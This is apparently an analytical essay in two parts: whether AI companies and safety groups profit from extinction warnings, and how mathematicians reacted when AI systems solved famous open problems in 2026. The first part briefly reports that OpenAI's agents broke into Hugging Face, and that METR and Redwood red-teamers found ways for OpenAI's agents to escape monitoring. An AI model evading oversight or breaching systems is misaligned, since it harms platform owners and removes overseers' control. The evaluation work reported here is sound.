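*Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. The timing of Anthropic's warnings also raised suspicion. In September 2026, weeks before the listing, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had called alignment a hard, unsolved problem, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Many people saw this as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

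Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence either way, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. It didn't deter investors, and Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied to these suspicions in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He separates three motives that critics attribute to the companies: advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from nearer harms such as plagiarism, and seeking rules that only large companies with political connections could meet. He calls all three accusations "clearly false", for three reasons.

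Alexander begins with people outside the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 per cent or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both now warn the public about these risks. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is not quite accurate, since Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, runs an AI company and isn't worried about these risks.

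The second reason is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who didn't yet work in technology, took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. By 2017 he was at OpenAI and worried about an arms race between AI companies. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories working with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money.

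Finally, Alexander argues that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb". Companies rarely sell a product by telling customers and governments that it may kill everyone, and doing so invites the government to ban it.

### What the replies leave standing

Alexander gives strong evidence that companies didn't invent the fear. Amodei could hardly have been promoting a share listing in 2013. The dates also help defend the non-profits, since Yudkowsky's institute turned to alignment years before there was much money in it, so grants didn't draw its founders to the subject.

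The dates are weaker evidence about people who arrived later. A donor who is afraid of AI will fund people who share that fear, and after ten years of such grants a larger share of the field will be worried than otherwise, even if everyone has been sincere. Unaffiliated researchers' opinions are better evidence here, because most of these researchers don't need safety grants.

A warning can be early and sincere and still benefit the company that gives it. Anthropic told Nolan that it wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", which is a commercial strategy as well as a moral one. A company can also believe in a danger and favour the rules that would suit it best. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training, which would mainly burden the largest developers, including his own company.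 The proposal is therefore poorly suited to holding back small rivals, although any slowdown at the frontier would also make it harder for others to overtake the leader.

Alexander's evidence slightly supports the charge of excessive closeness, which he was not addressing. If Amodei was debating strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, Anthropic's leaders were connected to the safety movement before the company existed.

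### What people did

People's costly decisions are better evidence than their opinions. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 9 September 2026 that he was resigning over fears that AI could cause human extinction. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon left two months before his shares were due to vest and probably gave up millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk in 2024, when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million.

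*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) gives a less flattering account. Goertzel, an AI researcher, says that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and that a network of like-minded people helped him publicise his departure. Even so, Goertzel thinks the fear is heartfelt. If Goertzel is right, the resignation is weaker evidence of what Coxon saw inside Anthropic, because he already held these views when he arrived. But it remains good evidence that he wasn't worrying for the money. Goertzel's account also raises the question of why someone with such fears had helped train models at two leading companies, which is close to Williams's complaint.

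Days later, the heads of the companies called for a slowdown. Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. His administration was worried about losing ground to China and about the stock market, which AI shares had lifted. The people who accuse safety groups of having a financial motive therefore have an economic interest of their own.

The table compares these and earlier events with what one would expect if each charge were right:

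| Charge | What one would expect | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profits live off alarm | Safety researchers never admit that the danger has shrunk | Groups campaigning against AI need the danger to look serious | Some researchers lowered their estimates, and Garriga-Alonso quit because he thought current methods would be enough |
| The field is too close to the companies | Company staff and grantees call the problem manageable | Leike, at Anthropic, wrote that alignment looks increasingly solvable | Hubinger, also at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence |
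| Companies profit from talk of danger | Warnings appear when they help the company and cost it nothing | Hubinger's post came shortly before the listing | The same leaders gave warnings long before they had anything to sell, and some staff gave up shares |

Neither charge explains the behaviour of the whole field, but each fits one group with a particular source of income better. An advocacy group that depends on small donations has the most reason to sound alarmed, while a researcher with unvested shares has the most reason to sound reassuring. A critic can therefore make either charge look convincing by choosing examples selectively.

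Resignations by pessimists also make an AI company's remaining safety staff more optimistic on average, just as the departure of optimists like Garriga-Alonso makes the independent field more pessimistic. Over time, these departures could make each side resemble its critics' description, even if no one changes their mind.

### The evaluators

Evaluators face both kinds of pressure. They have less work if AI turns out to be safe, so they have a financial interest in its dangers persisting. But they can't examine unreleased models without the companies' permission, so they also have a reason not to offend those companies. There's no reason to expect these opposing incentives to cancel out.

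Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to limit the harm a misaligned AI could do, depends heavily on Coefficient. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may only reflect a multi-year grant being recorded all at once, but it shows how much a single donor's decision can matter. Redwood has since run on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, enough for twelve years at its 2024 spending rate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators.

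METR, a non-profit that tests leading companies' models, has tried to avoid depending on one donor. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but its current supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual circle of funders. It still depends on the companies for access, which METR has pointed out no law obliges them to give.

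In autumn 2026 the companies formalized more of this access. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff can work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

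These are much better terms than Harrison got from the commissioners of longitude, who would not let him name somebody to check their computations. Evaluators have also published findings that embarrassed their hosts. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that researchers from METR and Redwood had found several ways for OpenAI's AI agents to escape monitoring. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) at all. This is good evidence that evaluators do not simply call everything manageable.

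The remaining problem is that the companies choose their evaluators and agree with them on what to examine. Suppose five equally honest evaluators use different methods and would report that a model misbehaves in 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of every 1,000 tests, respectively. If the company invites only the two with the lowest figures, the public sees an average of 1.5 instead of 3. This happens even if both report their results in full, and a right to publish without a veto doesn't help because the other three have no results to publish. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all the companies. The evaluators would still need to please the regulator, but the regulator wouldn't profit from a favourable result.

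## Mathematicians see their open problems solved by AI

Nobody has solved alignment, so nobody knows how the people who work on it would react to a solution. Mathematicians have already had to react to solutions in their own field. Between September and December 2026, technology companies' AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Mathematicians had built careers on such problems. They could hardly deny the new proofs, because computers could check most of them.

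### The theorem economy

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), David Bessis argued that mathematicians invent concepts, explain ideas and prove theorems, but only the theorems reliably lead to good jobs. Bessis, who left mathematical research more than fifteen years ago, calls the unwritten rules behind this an honour code. Under it, a new definition brings no credit, and explaining other people's work counts against the person who does it. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds".

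Bessis's own career followed these rules. His most original idea was a pair of definitions in a preprint that he never sent to a journal. He used one of them in a second paper to settle a classical conjecture in his area, and that paper made his reputation. He announced another result, without a proof, in a line at the bottom of his last conference slide. Because he had claimed it, nobody else could get much credit for writing out the proof, which was still unwritten in 2026.

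The system worked well enough while only people proved theorems. A hard conjecture usually needed a new concept, so a proof was good evidence that its author had found one. Other experts could also check a proof, which limited favouritism in hiring. Bessis thinks AI breaks the link between proofs and concepts because it can produce a proof without any concept that people can use elsewhere.

His main example is Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest way to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which won her a Fields Medal in 2022. The community behind Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, had spent years on a version that a computer could check. Early in 2026 a start-up called Math Inc built on their work, went silent, and then announced that it had finished. Its 200,000 lines of code are correct, but nobody has reorganised them into general definitions that other proofs could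 use. The company took the credit for being first, which leaves little reward for anyone who does that reorganising.

Some mathematicians question this account. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A critique of the mathematical economy*, argues that the comparison of theorems to currency is limited, and that neither paper counts nor citations alone make a researcher employable. A professor who commented on Bessis's essay had not noticed colleagues clinging to the honour code, but acknowledged that this might be because they weren't trying to settle age-old conjectures. The theorem economy is probably strongest in the elite departments that compete for mathematicians who are trying to settle them.

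### September to December

In February 2026 the Fields medallist Martin Hairer still thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'", because he had seen no language model come up with a genuinely new idea. The blog Computational Complexity (2026), which quoted him, compared AI to an early-career graduate student but warned that this could change quickly. By August OpenAI's next model had solved ten open problems for a total of about $2,000 in computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

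On 8 September AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions or can break down. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results at once. On 26 October it published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how much the count of prime numbers can differ from a known formula. He worked on it with the company's AI, Claude, for about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

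On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. One of the company's models found a counterexample, so the answer is no, as *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) explains.

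Even well-informed people had expected to wait longer. According to DeepTech, a month before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, publicly guessed that people and AI would find one together around 2050. In April Bessis had imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line proof within a year, but did not expect it to happen exactly that way.

Bessis (2026) writes in *Beyond the theorem economy* that, on the eve of a talk at the École normale supérieure in Paris on 18 November, he realised he had come to expect a proof as early as 2027 or 2028. Of the 763 followers who voted in his online poll, 40 per cent expected one from AI by the end of 2027, and another 24 per cent by the end of 2031. Alpöge's announcement came two days after the talk. Bessis now regards the fall of the theorem economy as both a "first-order disaster" and a "near-miracle". He told his audience that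 the subject affected everyone in the room except him, so he can speak more freely than most, though he is less up to date.

### Results that assumed a hypothesis

The October refutation hit a research area that had come to depend on an open question. The logic problem, 3-SAT, consists of *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. The task is to decide whether any combination of choices meets every condition. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about a million for 20 choices and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Researchers had found faster methods, but these still took about 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed number *c*. The exponential time hypothesis was that no method could do fundamentally better. A stronger version held that *c* had to approach 1 as each condition involved more choices.

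Many researchers took one of these hypotheses as a starting point. In 2015, for example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk used the strong hypothesis to study the problem of finding the fewest changes that turn one string of letters into another, which comes up in spell-checking and genetics. The standard method takes about *n*² steps for strings of *n* letters. Backurs and Indyk showed how to translate a logic problem into a pair of strings. A substantially faster method for strings would therefore solve logic problems faster than the hypothesis allowed, so anyone who believed the hypothesis could stop looking for one.

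That argument no longer works, because the strong hypothesis was disproved along with the ordinary one. The translation is still correct, but a faster method for strings, if one exists, would no longer contradict anything people believe. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), in *The New York Times*, reports that the arguments for the hardness of many other problems have failed in the same way. P versus NP, the question of whether 3-SAT can be solved in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, remains open. The exponent in the new algorithm grows more slowly than *n*, but the number of steps can still be huge. If the exponent were *n*/log₂*n*, for instance, 1,000 choices would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

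Specialists in this area had a clear interest in the hypothesis surviving, but there is no sign that they resisted the refutation. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The specialists also have new work, since for every lower bound that lost its support, it is now an open question whether a faster algorithm exists.

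Their incentives may also have delayed the discovery less deliberately. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the hypothesis is false and that, if it is, a year's work has a 2 per cent chance of refuting it. A year spent on refutation then has a one in a thousand chance of success, while the same year would almost certainly produce a publishable theorem that assumes the hypothesis. Researchers would therefore have chosen the more tractable work, partly because they sincerely held a belief that turned out to be wrong. But a refutation would have made its author famous, and nobody knows how many people tried and failed.

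### Credit for Navier–Stokes

The economist Joshua Gans observed in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that the Navier–Stokes solution should have made for one of the most exciting weeks in mathematics. Instead, mathematicians worried about how the problem had been solved. Within about a week, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration of a "severe misalignment" between their field and the technology industry, Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

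Attribution was already a grievance. The Leiden Declaration, which mathematicians issued in June and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, warned that AI companies were using published research without consent and bypassing peer review. The priority rule makes the problem worse when an AI system finishes a proof first, because the system may have drawn on thousands of papers without being able to identify which ones mattered.

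Mathematicians have always solved one another's open problems. In Bessis's account, one person states a problem, another invents a concept for some other purpose, and a third notices that the concept solves the problem and gets the reward. But the third person usually introduces new concepts and questions, so the others get something back. Bessis fears that people will patiently build up the literature and AI will repeatedly beat them to the last step.

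The Clay Mathematics Institute may have to make a formal decision about credit. In 2000 this private foundation offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman proved it using Richard Hamilton's method and turned down the money in 2010, saying that Hamilton deserved no less credit.

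Under the institute's rules, revised in 2018, a solution must appear in a recognised publication, and then at least two years must pass and mathematicians must generally accept it. Unless the rules change, the institute can't pay anyone for Navier–Stokes before September 2028 or for the Riemann hypothesis before November 2028. It can also include the author of earlier work in an award if the solution crucially depended on that work. This would be a sensible way to handle the Navier–Stokes dispute, although it would be hard to choose a few names from a literature that an AI system had read in full.

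The prize money probably mattered little to the companies. Bessis, who had heard that Google was leading a large effort on Navier–Stokes, called the million dollars "peanuts". The list was more useful to them as a set of targets the public already respected. Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, thinks her profession shares the blame. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026) writes that mathematicians were "amused or even flattered" when a foundation put a price on a few problems, and that they had made heroes of colleagues for technical prowess and publishing a lot in prestigious journals.

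### A survey of young mathematicians

People without permanent posts have the most to lose if proofs stop leading to jobs. Three graduate students in MIT's mathematics department, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, set out to survey their fellow students so that they could write to the department about AI. The questionnaire spread, and they received 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. They published the results in late October as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the main figures:

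| Subject | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% said it had fallen | 9% said it had risen |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% expected it to be harder | 7% expected it to be easier |
| Motivation for research | 77% had less | 10% had more |
| Using AI for research | 55% disliked it | 31% liked it |

Many of them use AI anyway. DeepTech reports that more than 60 per cent of those who use it for research pay for a subscription themselves. About 17 per cent of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, mostly from modest stipends. They seem to do so largely out of fear of falling behind.

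The sample is the survey's main weakness. People passed the questionnaire to one another, and those who were worried may have been keener to fill it in. If half of all young mathematicians had become less likely to stay, and they were a little over twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the result would still be 70 per cent. However, selection is unlikely to explain the whole imbalance. If equal numbers had become more and less likely to stay, the second group would have to have replied at almost eight times the rate of the first.

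The survey also measured feelings about the previous couple of months, and some of the 70 per cent will stay after all. Almost everyone answered before the bulk release of 6 October, and everyone before the Riemann proof, so the mood may well have worsened since. It had certainly been better in the summer, when a reporter for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from new graduate students to prominent professors. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future.

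Asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents said "very unhappy" and only six said "very happy". For these 86, then, the problem has value only while it is open or if they solve it themselves. That doesn't mean they wanted it to stay unsolved, since most of them presumably hoped to solve it. They also had no way of stopping anyone else from solving it, and many were paying for the tools that might solve it first.

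Senior mathematicians are divided over AI. *Maths et IA* (Gastineau, 2026) describes both stars and recent graduates who oppose AI outright, along with any colleagues willing to work with AI companies. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, explained publicly why he had not signed the September declaration.

### From proof to understanding

Several leading mathematicians now want the profession to reward understanding. In October, Etingof and Gerovitch proposed in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that departments pay more attention to talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, and stop treating papers alone as decisive. They want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records and to spend more time interpreting what AI produces. At Harvard in mid-November, Tao called for "maths 2.0" and asked colleagues to stop judging one another by how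 many problems they had solved, as Lausson reports in *« Les mathématiques sont infinies »* (2026).

A sceptic may see this as goal succession. Mathematicians claimed for a century that their job was to prove theorems, and they announced a different job in the same months that machines took over the old one. Like the March of Dimes after polio, they have also chosen a goal they are unlikely ever to achieve.

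The goal is much older than the AI results, though. Bill Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, wrote around 2010 that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis made a similar case in a book written before AI could prove anything of interest. He also quotes Descartes, who complained in 1628 that the ancient Greeks had published their results but hidden their way of thinking.

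Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives a small example of what somebody can gain from a problem without solving it. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no cube is the sum of two other cubes and that the same holds for every higher power. He looked at the gaps between successive cubes. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the gaps are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next are 6 and 6. He noticed that repeatedly taking gaps between *n*th powers always leads to a constant, which is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. He got nowhere near proving the theorem, but he learned something that a machine's proof would not have taught him.

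The turn to understanding is therefore best seen as a recovery from goal displacement, at least for people like Thurston. Proofs began as evidence of understanding, but departments came to reward them for their own sake. Thurston added, though, that he found it easier to write honestly because he no longer had to fear how others would judge him. If a Fields medallist felt that way, understanding can't have been the working goal of the people who hired junior staff. Bessis also admits that some mathematicians sincerely think the whole point is to solve unsolved problems, and for them a career spent explaining AI proofs would be a new job.

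Mathematicians who want to make AI proofs understandable can work on the Riemann proof, which runs to 17 million lines. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a version of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, though that is still far more than a person could easily take in. Hiring will show whether the profession values this work as it says it does. A department that gave someone a post for making the proof understandable would be taking a risk that few departments took before 2026.

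The drawback of this change is that understanding, unlike proof, has almost no clear criterion for success. Committees that judge candidates by conversation can more easily favour people they know or who talk like them, which the old rules helped prevent. Outsiders will also find it harder to tell whether the money they give to mathematics is achieving anything.

### Hard problems that fell quickly

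The timing of the solutions suggests that mathematicians had been trying hard, despite how quickly the problems were solved. The problems came from fluid flow, logic, number theory and the study of infinite-dimensional spaces, and different people worked on each. If each group had been quietly avoiding a solution to its own problem, there would be no reason for all the problems to be solved within three months. A new tool that works on many kinds of problem easily explains this.

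Nor did mathematicians release old solutions that they had been withholding. Anyone hiding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had no reason to keep it secret after 20 November. The closest case was an Italian who had worked on the hypothesis independently for almost 12 years and, according to DeepTech, hurriedly released an unfinished manuscript at about the same time. He had good reason to want the problem solved, as long as he solved it himself.

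Some problems may have stayed open because nobody knew enough of the literature. Bessis uses the term "Overhang" for the solutions already scattered across published papers, and expects it to be gigantic. He estimates that a professional mathematician reads a few hundred papers in a career, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Suppose a solution needs ideas from two unrelated papers, and each of 100,000 mathematicians knows a random 0.1 per cent of the literature. The chance that a given mathematician knows both papers is one in a million, so there is only about a 10 per cent chance that anybody does. Real mathematicians read mainly in their own area, so they are even less likely to know both papers, whereas a model trained on nearly all the literature starts with both.

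A problem whose solution connects different specialities is hard for people even if the solution is short. Career incentives make it harder, because a young mathematician who spent years reading outside their speciality would have fewer theorems to show for it. Bessis thinks most published research solves problems within comfortable reach, partly because sensible supervisors choose those for their students. Universities could probably have solved some problems like this earlier by paying people to look for connections between specialities.

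The ten problems solved in August cost $200 each, but that figure leaves out the cost of training the model and perhaps failed attempts on other problems. Navier–Stokes, by contrast, seems to have received far more effort. One mathematician told Bessis that Google had probably put more brainpower into it than the whole community ever had. If so, the problem stayed open partly because so few people were free to work on it, since no university would have let dozens of its staff spend years on one problem they might never solve.
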